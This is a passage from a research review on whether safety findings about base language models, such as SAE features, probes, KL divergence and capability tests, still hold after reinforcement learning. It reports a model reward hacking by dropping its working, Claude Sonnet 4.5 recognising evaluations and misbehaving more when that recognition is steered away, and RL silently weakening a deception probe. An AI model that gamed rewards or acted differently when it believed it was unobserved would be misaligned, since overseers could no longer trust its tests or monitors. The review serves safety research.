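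If RL supplies so little information, a model shouldn't need many parameters to store it. The AI company Thinking Machines tested this in *LoRA Without Regret* (2025). Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes a model's weights and trains a small add-on for each weight matrix. At the smallest setting, rank 1, the add-ons for Llama 3.1 8B total about 3 million parameters, under 0.04 per cent of the model's size. The company trained the model on about 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts at each, so the grader supplied at most about 320,000 bits, one per attempt. The rank-1 version did as well as one trained by updating all 8 billion weights. In larger runs on Qwen3 8B, LoRA again matched full training, and both versions learned to backtrack and check their own work.

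Even if RL could only bring out behaviours that the base model already has, that would offer little reassurance about how the trained model will behave. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) describes an argument for this limit that some people base on figures like these, which is that RL supplies too few bits to do more. But twenty bits are enough to single out one of a million things that a base model can do, and training can then make that one thing the default. In the add-on experiments, a tiny change to the network was likewise enough to produce long, self-checking reasoning.

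The count of bits also covers only the score, but each update depends on the text of the rollout too, including the task and the context in which the model acted. The model's rollouts depend partly on chance, so its weights can drift in directions that no grader rewarded. A finding about the base model can fail to hold for the trained model because of this drift, even though the drift contains no useful information.

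Ord notes that one bit is the maximum for pass/fail tasks, and a model may learn less. A grader that gives partial credit can supply more, though he doubts a model could use more than a few bits. He adds that information varies in value. Knowing whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always useful, while much of what pretraining supplies concerns details like the exact wording of a forum comment.

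His best guess is that RL works so well because it teaches a narrow range of tasks in great depth. If he is right, base-model findings about subjects far from the training tasks should mostly still hold after RL. But in the Countdown experiment described earlier, RL on an arithmetic puzzle affected refusals, which is a reason for caution.

Denser training signals avoid the one-bit limit. *sft v rl* (2025), a blog post about the information argument, points out that if each token is rewarded, the maximum can grow with the length of the rollout. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 with a dense signal it calls targeted textual feedback. If the model calls an unavailable tool, gets an error message and carries on, that one mistake among hundreds of tool calls barely affects the final reward. Cursor therefore inserts a short hint at that point in the rollout, such as a list of the available tools, and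 calculates the model's probabilities with the hint in view. The hint makes the wrong tool less likely and a valid one more likely. Training then moves the model's probabilities without the hint toward those with it, for that turn only.

Every token in the corrected turn now has its own target, which gives a probability for every possible next token. The method may not add much to the model's knowledge, because the targets come from the model's own response to the hint. But it looks like an efficient way to change habits, and Cursor applied it to coding style and to how the model communicates. Even a small amount of compute used this way could change a model's dispositions enough that a finding about them from the base model no longer holds.

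### Which weights change

Mukherjee and colleagues compared public checkpoints from before and after RL, counting DPO and similar methods as RL. They treated a weight as unchanged if its stored value moved by no more than 0.00001. By this test, RL left between 68.5 and 96 per cent of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6 to 15 per cent unchanged. The weights that RL did change were spread across nearly every layer.

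Researchers repeated two training runs, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. The new models did at least as well as the originals on average, and more than 90 per cent of their weights matched those of the originals. The KL penalty had almost no effect on the share of weights left unchanged, which was 69.8 per cent with it and 68.8 per cent without. The source of the training text mattered much more. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left 91 per cent of weights unchanged, while DPO on text unlike the model's own left about 7 per cent unchanged.

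Rounding accounts for part of the result. These models store weights in bfloat16, a format that keeps two or three significant digits. For a weight near 0.02, neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart. At the learning rate Zhu and colleagues used, one step moves a weight by roughly 0.000001, so it takes about 60 steps in the same direction before the stored value changes. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training with more precise 32-bit numbers, the models performed just as well, but training no longer left weights unchanged. Zhu and colleagues found that a higher learning rate had much the same effect.

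Zhu and colleagues think rounding is only part of the explanation. Their training software keeps a more precise running total of the updates, so small changes that consistently point the same way eventually show up. Some weights must therefore receive larger or more consistent updates than others. In five RL runs from the same starting model, with different data and methods, the changed weights overlapped more than chance would predict. They also rearranged parts of two layers in a Qwen3 4B base model without changing what the layers computed, and in those layers the overlap with an ordinary run fell to chance. The structure left by pretraining therefore seems to influence which weights RL changes. This gives some support for studying the base model, although knowing where the changes will occur isn't enough to predict their effects.

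The same team replaced the fixed tolerance with a test of whether the stored value had changed at all. Under the old test, a tiny weight could double from 0.000001 to 0.000002 and still count as unchanged. Under the stricter test, RL left 36 to 92 per cent of weights unchanged. The lowest figures, 38 and 36 per cent, came from two versions of ProRL, Nvidia's RL training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model for an unusually long run of more than 3,000 steps. In three other models with the same starting point, 46 to 54 per cent of weights were unchanged. ProRL also used a wider mix of tasks, so its length may not fully explain the difference. Zhu and colleagues' own main runs lasted 150 to 320 steps.

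DeepSeek-R1-Zero's weights seem to suggest the opposite, but they offer little evidence about what happens near parity because the model's RL used too little compute. Mukherjee and colleagues found 86 per cent of the weights unchanged after more than 8,000 steps, though they used the older test. Thinking Machines puts the run at 10,400 steps and 5.3 million rollouts, which is long by the standards of these studies but only about a fortieth of the rollouts in the parity example. Even at 32,000 tokens each, the longest reasoning that Ord reports for R1, the rollouts would total about 170 billion tokens. By the earlier formula, R1-Zero's RL therefore used less than 2 per cent as much compute as its pretraining.

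These counts also measure change from the model that entered RL, which is often not the base model. Supervised fine-tuning had already changed 97 per cent of the weights in ProRL's starting model. A network's internal activity can change even when most of its weights stay the same. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) found generally stronger and more varied internal activity after RL in models of about 7 billion parameters, but no consistent change after DPO.

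### What predicts lost abilities

The number of changed weights matters for safety analysis only if it helps predict which findings will stop holding. Shenfeld and colleagues tested several possible predictors of forgetting, the loss of old abilities during new training. They trained Qwen2.5 3B Instruct on maths, science questions and tool use, with supervised fine-tuning in some runs and RL in others. The RL runs had no KL penalty and made one pass through the data. They then tested the models on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, truthfulness and coding. The RL models learned the new tasks with almost no loss of older abilities, while the supervised fine-tuned models lost older abilities as they improved on the new tasks.

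To find out why, the researchers built a much smaller experiment that they could run hundreds of times. They pretrained a simple network on two tasks, recognising clothing and telling even digits from odd ones, then trained it further on the digit task alone. The network answered with a digit, and any even digit counted as correct for an even image, so it could solve the task in many different ways. They measured forgetting by how much worse the network became at recognising clothing.

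KL divergence from the original network, measured on the digit task, accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting, while measures of weight change accounted for 34 to 58 per cent. In the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71 per cent. Fine-tuning the small network on correct answers chosen to keep it as close as possible to the original caused even less forgetting than RL. RL's advantage therefore seems to come from staying close to the starting model, and a run that moves further could lose that advantage.

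KL divergence is a better measure of change than compute or the number of weights changed, at least for small models and general abilities. Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know whether the relationship holds at frontier scale. Their benchmarks did not test whether a model refuses harmful requests or looks for ways to cheat.

KL divergence depends on which model comes first. Shenfeld and colleagues' best predictor was KL(π₀ ‖ π), which averages over what the original model would do, while the usual penalty is KL(π ‖ π₀), which averages over what the trained model does. If the original model refuses a harmful request half the time and the trained model refuses once in 10,000 attempts, KL(π₀ ‖ π) is 5.6 bits and KL(π ‖ π₀) is 1 bit. If a dangerous behaviour instead rises from one attempt in a billion to one in two, KL(π₀ ‖ π) is 1 bit and KL(π ‖ π₀) is 14 bits.

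A model can therefore score low on the predictor and still have a dangerous new behaviour, and a KL penalty does not guarantee that the model will keep refusing. With β at 0.1, the formula for the optimum implies that a grader scoring compliance 0.1 higher than refusal would cut refusals in this example from 50 to about 27 per cent. Cutting them to one in 10,000 would take a gap of about 0.92, and a pass/fail grader that passed only compliant answers would produce a larger gap than that. To check whether base-model findings still hold, researchers would need to measure the divergence in both directions, on prompts where the behaviour in question could appear.

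## Whether internal features and probes survive reinforcement learning

KL divergence compares only a model's outputs. SAEs and probes work on the activations inside the model, which may have changed more or less.

### Dictionaries trained on base models

Early evidence comes from chat models. In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained separate SAEs on base models and on the chat models built from them. They then replaced each chat model's activations at a middle layer with the base SAE's reconstruction and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. On Mistral-7B, the base SAE did almost as well as the chat model's own SAE, though it used more features at a time. Qwen 1.5 0.5B gave similar results.

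The swap failed on Gemma v1 2B, which the researchers attributed to an unusually large difference between its base and chat weights. It also failed on activations with extreme values, which occur mostly at the first token of a text or at line breaks. These make up less than 1 per cent of all activations, and the main comparison excluded them. For Mistral, the researchers solved this problem by training the base SAE a little further on the chat model's activations. This took 5 million tokens, compared with 800 million for training a new SAE.

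A follow-up, *Do sparse autoencoders (SAEs) transfer*, also found much larger losses on a small Gemma model than on Mistral-7B. Some individual Gemma features still seemed to match after fine-tuning, even though the SAE as a whole did badly. The paper concluded that transfer depends on the model and on how developers fine-tune it.

Marks and colleagues' evidence that SAEs usually carry over comes partly from these experiments and partly from Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*. During that model's training, Anthropic compared its features on tests that tempt it to misbehave, and four became more active as training went on. Anthropic labelled them "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and "rationalism and AI safety", and thinks the model was increasingly recognising the tests as tests. A list of features made early in training could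 have included all four without showing that they would become important.

### One dictionary for a whole RL run

Feature numbers don't match between separately trained SAEs, so feature 500 in one is unrelated to feature 500 in the other. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, avoid this problem with a method called Fixed-SAE Track. They train one SAE on pooled activations from checkpoints saved throughout an RL run, then freeze it and use it to describe each checkpoint. A feature's drift is the change in its average activation between the first checkpoint and the last.

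The main run trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics for 600 steps and saved 13 checkpoints, including the starting model. The largest drift of any feature was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27, near the output. Roughly ten features accounted for much of the change, and about 86 per cent of the strengthening happened in the first 50 steps. The features that grew stronger represented arithmetic operators, mathematical notation and breaks between steps, while those that grew weaker represented the objects in a problem, units and connecting words.

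The pattern across layers is more reliable than the reported sizes of the drifts, because elsewhere the paper lists drifts of up to 0.81 for single features, more than ten times the stated maximum, and does not explain the difference.

To find out whether the strengthened features caused the model's improvement, the researchers added their directions to the activations of the starting model, a technique called steering. The grader used in RL accepted an answer only if it was correct and inside a particular wrapper, so they scored correctness and format separately:

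| | Before RL | Before RL, with steering | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and in the wrapper | 5.0% | 19.2% | 17.5% |
| In the wrapper | 9.2% | 60.0% | 53.3% |
| Correct in any format | 27.5% | 33.3% | 30.8% |

Steering matched RL on the strict score, and random directions did not have the same effect. But when correct answers in any format are counted, the confidence intervals overlap so much that neither method clearly made the model better at mathematics. The short RL run mostly taught the model to put its answers in the format the grader required.

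A few worked examples in the prompt can produce some of the same improvement as RL. In a separate comparison, they raised the score before RL on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 39.6 to 74.8 per cent, and the score after RL was 76.0. On the harder MATH-500 set, examples raised the score from 36.0 to only 45.2 per cent, while the score after RL was 61.4.

The team also looked for problems that only RL had made solvable. They found 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before RL when always choosing the most likely token, but got right after RL. The pre-RL model solved every one of these problems at least once in 64 randomly sampled attempts, with an average success rate of 23.5 per cent on a single attempt.

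A schedule that gradually lowered the learning rate caused the apparent plateau in the 600-step main run. When the researchers continued training for 2,000 steps at a constant rate, the share of correct answers, regardless of format, rose from 30.0 to 40.8 per cent. This was a real gain in reasoning that the main run did not show.

Du, Tang and colleagues also identified a set of features involved in arithmetic. Removing them from the model after RL lowered its correctness on GSM8K from 35.8 to 24.2 per cent, while removing a set of formatting features changed it by less than a point. But holding the arithmetic features at a high level in the pre-RL model raised correctness by only about 6 points, compared with about 34 from RL. Before RL, these features faded as the model wrote an answer, but after RL they stayed active. A list of the pre-RL model's features would include the arithmetic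 ones but would not show this difference in timing.

In one run, the model stopped showing its work on its training problems and gave only a tagged answer, which the researchers call reward hacking. Its average response on these problems fell from 205 tokens to 9, but it still earned high rewards. The arithmetic features stayed stable and the model still wrote normal solutions to new problems, so an auditor who looked only at those features, or only at new problems, would have missed the change.

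The study leaves open whether RL can create new features. Its main model was already instruction-tuned, so the measurements do not start from a base model. The study measures drift at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. The SAE also leaves about half the variation in the activations unexplained, and a new feature could be in that half. Du, Tang and colleagues announce a synthetic test with features known in advance but report no results. In models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, formatting features again grew most, but experiments that removed features were inconclusive.

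### Few new features, but continuing turnover

In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained two copies each of the base models Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B. They trained one copy with RL on 47,000 mathematics problems and the other with supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions to the same problems. They then trained crosscoders, including one that covers the base, fine-tuned and RL models together.

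A crosscoder learns a separate output vector for each feature in each model. The length of the vector shows how much the feature contributes to that model's activations. For a base model and its RL descendant, Shi and colleagues calculate

s = ‖d_RL‖ / (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_RL‖)

where d is the feature's output vector and ‖d‖ is its length. A feature that contributes equally to both models has s = 0.5, and a feature found only in the RL model has s = 1. Most features were close to 0.5. Supervised fine-tuning produced many features above 0.8, some of them close to 1, while RL produced very few near either end. The pattern was the same in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

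The researchers also trained a new crosscoder at each of five points during training and listed the 50 features most distinctive of the trained model. Many features stayed on the list from one point to the next during supervised fine-tuning, but during RL, successive lists had almost nothing in common until late in training.

This turnover may be partly an artefact. Shi and colleagues warn that features from separately trained crosscoders are not directly comparable, yet the lists come from five separate crosscoders. The high overlap during supervised fine-tuning suggests the comparison works to some extent. But if RL produces few distinctive features, many candidates for the top 50 will have almost equal scores. Small random differences between crosscoders could then reshuffle the list even if the model had barely changed.

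The team next looked for features that might explain why training on mathematics improved answers in other subjects. From five sets of science, medical and common-sense questions, they selected the questions that the base model got wrong and the RL model got right. They kept the features that were more active in the RL model on all five sets, which left 50 features in the 4-billion-parameter model and 16 in the 7-billion-parameter model.

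Switching these features off made the smaller RL model fail 14 to 46 per cent of the selected questions, depending on the set, and the larger one 20 to 44 per cent. When the features were fixed at a high value in the base models, the smaller model answered 21 to 38 per cent of the questions correctly and the larger 12.5 to 56 per cent. Results were similar on two further sets of questions that were not used to choose the features. Shi and colleagues conclude that the base models already had the necessary knowledge but did not normally activate it.

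The selection of questions makes these effects look stronger than they are. The RL model starts with every answer right and the base model with every answer wrong, so any disturbance can only lower the RL model's score and raise the base model's. Random guessing would get 25 per cent right on OpenBookQA, which offers four choices, twice the 12.5 per cent that the larger base model achieved. The paper gives no comparison with randomly chosen features. On the common-sense questions, the larger model's overall score fell after RL, from 77.6 to 76.1 per cent, so some of its apparent successes there may be due to chance. The experiments show that the features can affect answers, but they don't establish that a small set of features controls generalisation.

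### Familiar directions with different effects

The backtracking direction described earlier exists in the base model but has an effect only in the reasoning model. Venhoff and colleagues had already steered reasoning models into backtracking. Ward and colleagues built on that work and took their own direction from a point 8 to 13 tokens before the model changes approach. The direction does not simply make the word "wait" more likely, so it probably represents something more abstract that leads a reasoning model to reconsider.

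However, the direction is a poor detector of backtracking. It was active through much of the text, sometimes without backtracking, and the model sometimes backtracked when the direction was inactive. Ward and colleagues suspect that several directions work together. Adding random noise to the activations also increased backtracking somewhat, though much less than their direction did.

A feature's effect also depends on how the rest of the network uses it. Zhang and colleagues estimated how much each connection between parts of a network contributed to its output, using only questions that a model answered correctly both before and after RL. In DeepSeek-Math 7B, the average strength of the connections rose by 19 per cent on one set of problems at one of the settings they tried, but on a set of college problems it fell slightly at three of the four settings. An auditor using an SAE trained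 on a single layer could find the same features before and after such changes and miss the shift in the connections between them.

### Frozen probes

Even a modest change in a concept's direction can badly weaken a probe. In an invented example, a deception probe's scores for honest and deceptive text form two bell curves of equal width, with centres three standard deviations apart. With the alarm threshold halfway between them, the probe misses 6.7 per cent of deceptive text and wrongly flags 6.7 per cent of honest text. RL then turns the direction for deception so that its cosine similarity with the old one is 0.74, the figure that Ward and colleagues found for backtracking. If the honest scores stay the same, the centres are now 2.2 standard deviations apart. At the same threshold, the probe still wrongly flags 6.7 per cent of honest text but misses 24 per cent of deceptive text, so checking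 only the false alarms would not reveal the change.

Marks and colleagues are fairly optimistic about deception probes. Their persona model implies that an assistant's deception will produce activations much like those for the deception of human characters in pretraining text, so researchers could use ordinary text to find the relevant directions. Some related directions, such as one that separates assistant-like characters from others, already exist in base models.

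The direct test is to train a probe before RL and run it unchanged afterwards. The truthfulness probe of Du, Li and colleagues passed a similar test, but they compared a base model with a fully post-trained one, so their result does not isolate the effect of RL.

Anthropic came close to such a test with Claude Sonnet 4.5, although it steered the model instead of running a probe. It pushed the model's activations away from 14 directions, one at a time, while the model worked through 100 scenarios where it could do things like delete incriminating files. Four of the directions were the features that had grown during training, six were other SAE features with labels such as "living in a simulation or dream", and four came from contrasting prompts. To get one of those last four, Anthropic subtracted the activations for "The following is a real scenario" from those for the same sentence with "fictional"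 in place of "real".

Without this intervention, the model never misbehaved, and more than 80 per cent of the time it said that it might be in a test. Pushing against any of the directions made it say this less often, and for some directions misconduct also rose, to at most 8 or 9 per cent. Intervening on ten random SAE features produced no misconduct. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11 per cent of the same scenarios.

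Anthropic then repeated the experiment on an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5. Pushing against almost any of the directions stopped the model's remarks about tests, and misconduct rose more than in the final model, in some cases above Sonnet 4's rate. The directions still affected behaviour after further training, but less strongly. Anthropic infers that the model's behaviour had improved partly for reasons unrelated to recognising tests. A safety argument based on the size of the effect in the earlier snapshot would have been out of date by release. The comparison does not include the base model or separate the effects of RL from those of other training.

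The effect also depended on the scenario. Pushing against the directions raised misconduct from zero to a few per cent in tests of whether the model would sabotage research, but left it at zero in tests involving financial crime.

Like Ward's direction, the four features were much better for steering than for detection. When Anthropic used them to identify misconduct in 1,000 responses from the earlier snapshot, the features did only slightly better than chance. A direction can therefore influence misconduct without being useful for detecting it.

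More recently, Anthropic has reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations appear to largely distinguish evaluations from real use. A newly trained probe might therefore work well on that model, but this doesn't show that an old one would. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of Anthropic's methods, the company trained its SAE for Claude Mythos Preview on a snapshot from post-training. This avoids relying on a base-model SAE, but one must still assume that the new SAE works after any training that follows the snapshot.

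### What the tools can miss

Crosscoders can make a concept that was already in the base model look as if fine-tuning created it. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) note in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that earlier work had found concepts with no direction in the base model. As their title suggests, the way a crosscoder enforces sparsity can distort comparisons between base and fine-tuned models.

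The training objective that Shi and colleagues used shows how this could happen. For a single feature in one model, let c be the size of its true contribution to the activations and ĉ the size that the crosscoder gives it. Ignoring other features, training minimises

(c − ĉ)² + βĉ

The second term is a penalty that keeps the description sparse. The best value is ĉ = c − β/2, or zero if c is smaller than β/2. Shi and colleagues set β to 2, so every contribution shrinks by 1, or to zero if it is smaller than 1. If a concept contributes 5 in the RL model and 1 in the base, the crosscoder's values are 4 and 0. Then s is 1, and the concept looks new even though the base model had it at a fifth of the strength.

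The penalty is also the same whether two models share one feature or each have a separate one. A crosscoder may therefore split a shared concept in two, which again makes it look as though training created a new feature. Both errors would inflate the count of new features, so Shi's finding that RL adds few holds up well against them. But the penalty also hides weak features, so a new feature that contributed less than 1 in the RL model would not appear in the results.

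The choice of training text may also have limited which features the crosscoders could find. Shi's team trained them on general text and on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, not on text from the RL models in the study. A feature that is active only when one of those models exploits a loophole in a grader, for example, might never activate on such text.

The choice of SAE also affects which features RL appears to strengthen most. Du, Tang and colleagues trained five kinds of SAE on the same activations and compared the features that had strengthened most in each. The sparser kinds agreed only partly with each other, with a cosine similarity of about 0.30, compared with 0.05 for random directions. Agreement between the sparser and denser kinds was close to random. But all five showed formatting becoming stronger and problem content becoming weaker, so this general finding is more trustworthy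 than any list of individual features.

Researchers may also be looking at the wrong layers. Kissane et al. and Shi et al. each studied a middle layer. In Fixed-SAE Track, the largest drift near the output was more than four times the drift at layer 13, about halfway through the network. An SAE that works well in the middle of a model could therefore still miss most of what RL changed.

The warning from Marks and colleagues about easily interpreted features applies to all these methods. Suppose a model has 1,000 features after RL, of which 700 come from pretraining and 300 are new. If researchers can interpret 60 per cent of the old features but only 10 per cent of the new ones, they would identify 420 old features and 30 new ones, and conclude that 93 per cent came from pretraining when the true figure is 70 per cent. A larger sample would not correct this error, because the new features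 would still be harder to interpret.

### What longer runs might do

Most of these studies used small models, and those that report training length used little RL. The last row of the table gives the parity example for comparison.

| Study | Model size | Training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kissane and colleagues | 0.5, 2 and 7 billion | Chat tuning, amount of RL not given | Base SAEs worked on two models and failed on one |
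| *Do sparse autoencoders (SAEs) transfer* | About 2 and 7 billion | Fine-tuning, amount of RL not given | Much larger losses on Gemma than on Mistral |
| Ward and colleagues | 8 billion | Imitation of a reasoning model, no direct RL | Shared direction, effective only after training |
| Zhang and colleagues | Four pairs of about 7 billion | RL on mathematics, length not given | Generally stronger connections, with exceptions |
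| Du, Tang and colleagues | 1.5 billion in the main run | 600 steps, then 2,000 more in a separate test | Small drift, mostly in formatting, with later gains in reasoning |
| Shi and colleagues | 4, 7 and 8 billion | One pass through 47,000 problems | Few new features, high apparent turnover |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5, size not given | Part of post-training, length not given | Test-related directions still worked, with less effect on misconduct |
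| Parity example | 32 billion active | 225 million rollouts | Not tested |

The small number of new features and the continuing turnover are consistent with two different forecasts for longer runs. RL may keep rearranging a fixed stock of concepts, in which case an SAE trained on the base model would remain useful even after a very long run, although researchers would have to keep checking which features mattered. Or RL may slowly add new features, so that a long enough run produces many that the base model lacked. These two possibilities would look much the same after one pass through 47,000 problems.

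Shi's RL runs made eight attempts at each problem, or 376,000 rollouts in all, about 1/600 of the number in the parity example. Taking 600 times as many steps would move the features only about 24 times as far if the steps go in random directions, but 600 times as far if they all go in the same direction.

The late increase in overlap between Shi's lists could mean that the features were stabilising, which would favour the idea of a fixed stock. But in Fixed-SAE Track, the plateau disappeared when the learning rate stayed constant, so the late increase may not show this. Fixed-SAE Track also gives each forecast some support, because most of the formatting changes came early while reasoning kept improving for much longer.

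Counting RL-only features at several points in a much longer run would help show whether RL adds a fixed number of features or keeps adding more. If the number is fixed, the count should level off while the learning rate is still high. Otherwise it should keep rising, and an SAE trained on the base model would gradually describe less of the RL-trained model.

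## Whether base-model tests bound what a trained model can do

To rule out a dangerous ability, a developer needs to know what the trained model can do, regardless of which features it uses. The usual inference is that if the base model can't do a task even in many attempts, it won't be able to after RL. Whether this holds depends on how many attempts the tester makes and on whether RL only makes existing abilities more reliable or also adds new ones.

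### What a thousand failures rule out

Researchers measure ability over repeated attempts with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A base model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average (a pass@1 of 0.1 per cent) has a pass@1,000 of 63 per cent, so it would fail all 1,000 attempts 37 per cent of the time. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts would fail all 1,000 about 90 per cent of the time. As a rule of thumb, k attempts without a success rule out success rates above about 3/k at 95 per cent confidence, so after 1,000 failures the true rate could still be 0.3 per cent.

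RL can improve on a success rate that low. Spreading the rollouts of the parity example over DeepSeek's coding tasks gave about 9,100 attempts per task. At a success rate of one in 10,000, there is a 60 per cent chance that at least one attempt succeeds, and at 0.3 per cent, about 27 would be expected to succeed. Under the KL-penalised optimum described earlier, with β at 0.1, a rate of one in 10,000 rises to 69 per cent. To rule out rates above one in a million, a tester would need about 3 million attempts with no successes.

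### The case that RL only brings out existing abilities

*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) states the elicitation position in its strongest form, that no amount of post-training can bring out an ability the model never acquired in pretraining. It presents this as an interpretation, not an experimental result. Much of the evidence for a weaker version comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025).

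The study compared models before and after RL on mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The mathematics comparison used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B, on six benchmarks ranging from GSM8K to AIME 2024. The RL models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and overtook them on every benchmark as the number of attempts rose to the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. Coding and visual reasoning showed the same pattern, although those comparisons started from models that had already had some post-training.

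An invented example shows how a base model can overtake its RL-trained version when both get more attempts. The base model solves each of 100 problems in 2 per cent of attempts. RL makes it solve 60 of them every time and the other 40 never. With one attempt per problem, the RL model solves 60 and the base model about 2. With about 46 attempts, the base model also solves about 60, and with 256 it solves about 99, while the RL model still solves 60.

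Yue and colleagues saw something like this during one of their own runs. The share of training problems that the model solved in one attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while pass@256 fell. On AIME, the base model could also solve nearly all the problems that the RL model could solve. The base model was also fairly likely to write the RL model's answers, though that check used only two problems, with 16 answers from each model. Training the base model to imitate a stronger model, by contrast, raised pass@k at every k tested.

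Even if RL never does more than this, a base model's failure in a few samples gives little assurance that the trained model will fail too. In a comparison of six RL algorithms, the base model's pass@256 was always more than 40 points above the RL model's pass@1. The base model could solve all those problems, but RL had not yet made the solutions reliable. Du, Tang and colleagues provide a smaller example, 29 problems that the base model solved within 64 attempts. Anyone who accepts the elicitation position should therefore treat a task that the base model completes once in 256 attempts as one that further RL might make routine.

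### Evidence that RL can add abilities

Du, Tang and colleagues cite Nvidia's ProRL as evidence for the opposing view that prolonged RL can expand the set of problems a model can solve. The original ProRL run lasted just over 2,000 steps and a later version more than 3,000, while one of the coding models in Yue's comparison was trained for 832. But ProRL also used a wider mix of tasks, which may matter as much as the length of training.

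*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, by Yuan, Chen and colleagues, reports a more controlled test of whether RL can teach a model to combine skills. The model first learned individual skills through next-token prediction, on a task designed to be new to it. RL on the individual skills improved them but did not teach the model to combine them. RL on simple combinations did teach this, and the model could then handle more complex combinations. The paper also reports that this ability carried over to a completely different task, provided the model had already learned the individual skills for that task.

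Testing a base model for a dangerous ability may not show whether RL could produce that ability. Suppose a base model can find a flaw in a program and can write code that exploits a known flaw, but never manages both in one attempt. It would fail a test of the whole attack, but RL on simple combinations of skills might be enough to make it capable of the attack.

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, concluded that RL can teach a model new algorithms, but only with the right training. Performance jumped suddenly on some problems and did not improve at all on others. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found, in experiments on synthetic reasoning problems, that post-training produced genuine improvements only when pretraining had already established the basic operations. This fits Yuan's result, where the model also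 already had the individual skills. Neither result supports treating a base model's failure at a combined task as a limit on what it can do after training.

### How pretraining and RL interact in chess

The most detailed measurements come from Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They used chess because they could control everything a model had read and check every move. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on reasoning written out as possible continuations in chess notation, and then trained them with reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Each attempt at a puzzle earned a reward of 1 if the model found every move of the solution, and 0 otherwise.

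From 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, they fitted a joint scaling law:

R = f(L) + g(N, D) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

R is the share of medium-difficulty puzzles that the model solves in one attempt after RL compute C. The reference level, C_ref, is 10²⁰ FLOP. L is the pretraining loss, a measure of how badly the pretrained model predicts moves in games it has not seen, so f(L) is the predicted score at the reference level. N and D again stand for parameters and pretraining tokens. The function g gives the improvement from each tenfold increase in RL compute. The two functions are

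f(L) = a + b exp(−cL)

g(N, D) = d + e log₁₀ D + h log₁₀ N

The fitted values of a, b and c are about 0.031, 130 and 12.85. Lowering the pretraining loss from 0.55 to 0.50 therefore raises the predicted score at the reference level from about 14 to 24 per cent. Pretraining on ten times as many tokens also increased the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute, by between 1.6 and 1.9 percentage points when the researchers refitted the law with one model size left out at a time. Model size had a smaller effect.

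If nobody has trained the model yet, a second formula predicts its loss:

L = 0.412 + A/N^0.40 + B/D^0.68

A and B are further fitted constants, and 0.412 is the loss that would remain however large the model and its data became. When the loss was calculated from this formula, the law's predictions for runs left out of the fit had a typical error of 1.9 percentage points, compared with 1.0 when the loss was measured. The error rose to 4.8 points when the researchers predicted results for the largest of the four model sizes, 680 million parameters, from the three smaller ones.

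The law is a straight-line approximation to the S-shaped curve of Khatri and colleagues, so it holds only while the model is well below its ceiling. Only the 20-million-parameter models were trained long enough to reveal their ceilings, which ranged from 12 to 47 per cent and were higher for models with lower pretraining loss. This supports a moderate version of the elicitation position, in which pretraining strongly affects how far RL can go even though the pretrained model cannot yet perform at that level.

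Shen and colleagues then used the law to find the best split of a fixed compute budget between pretraining and RL. The best RL share rose from about 20 per cent for a 50-million-parameter model to 28 per cent for a 680-million-parameter one. The predicted score changes little near the optimum, so the exact percentages matter less than the upward trend. They count 10N FLOP per rollout token because a reference model also processes the text. Under the earlier 8N formula, the 28 per cent share would be about 24 per cent. Starting RL early from a poorly pretrained model was a bad use of a small compute budget.

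These budgets reached at most 10²¹ FLOP, about 1/3,000 of the pretraining compute in the parity example, and the researchers warn against applying the numbers to language models. But they found the same general pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text. They applied RL to 14 checkpoints trained on between 10 and 200 billion tokens, and those with lower loss again scored higher after RL and improved faster.

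The study also found that RL sharpened the model's existing preferences among moves on average, but the amount of sharpening varied a lot between positions. If RL only sharpened preferences, it would raise the probability of every move to the same power and rescale the results, which could never change the order of the moves. With a power of 2, for example, three moves with probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent would end up at 78, 20 and 2 per cent. This rule fitted only moderately well.

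On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it more often raised a correct move from below 5 per cent probability into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves more often. The strengthening of wrong moves helps explain why pass@16 stayed nearly flat for the larger models, and sometimes fell, while pass@1 kept rising. More pretraining was often a better way than RL to raise pass@16.

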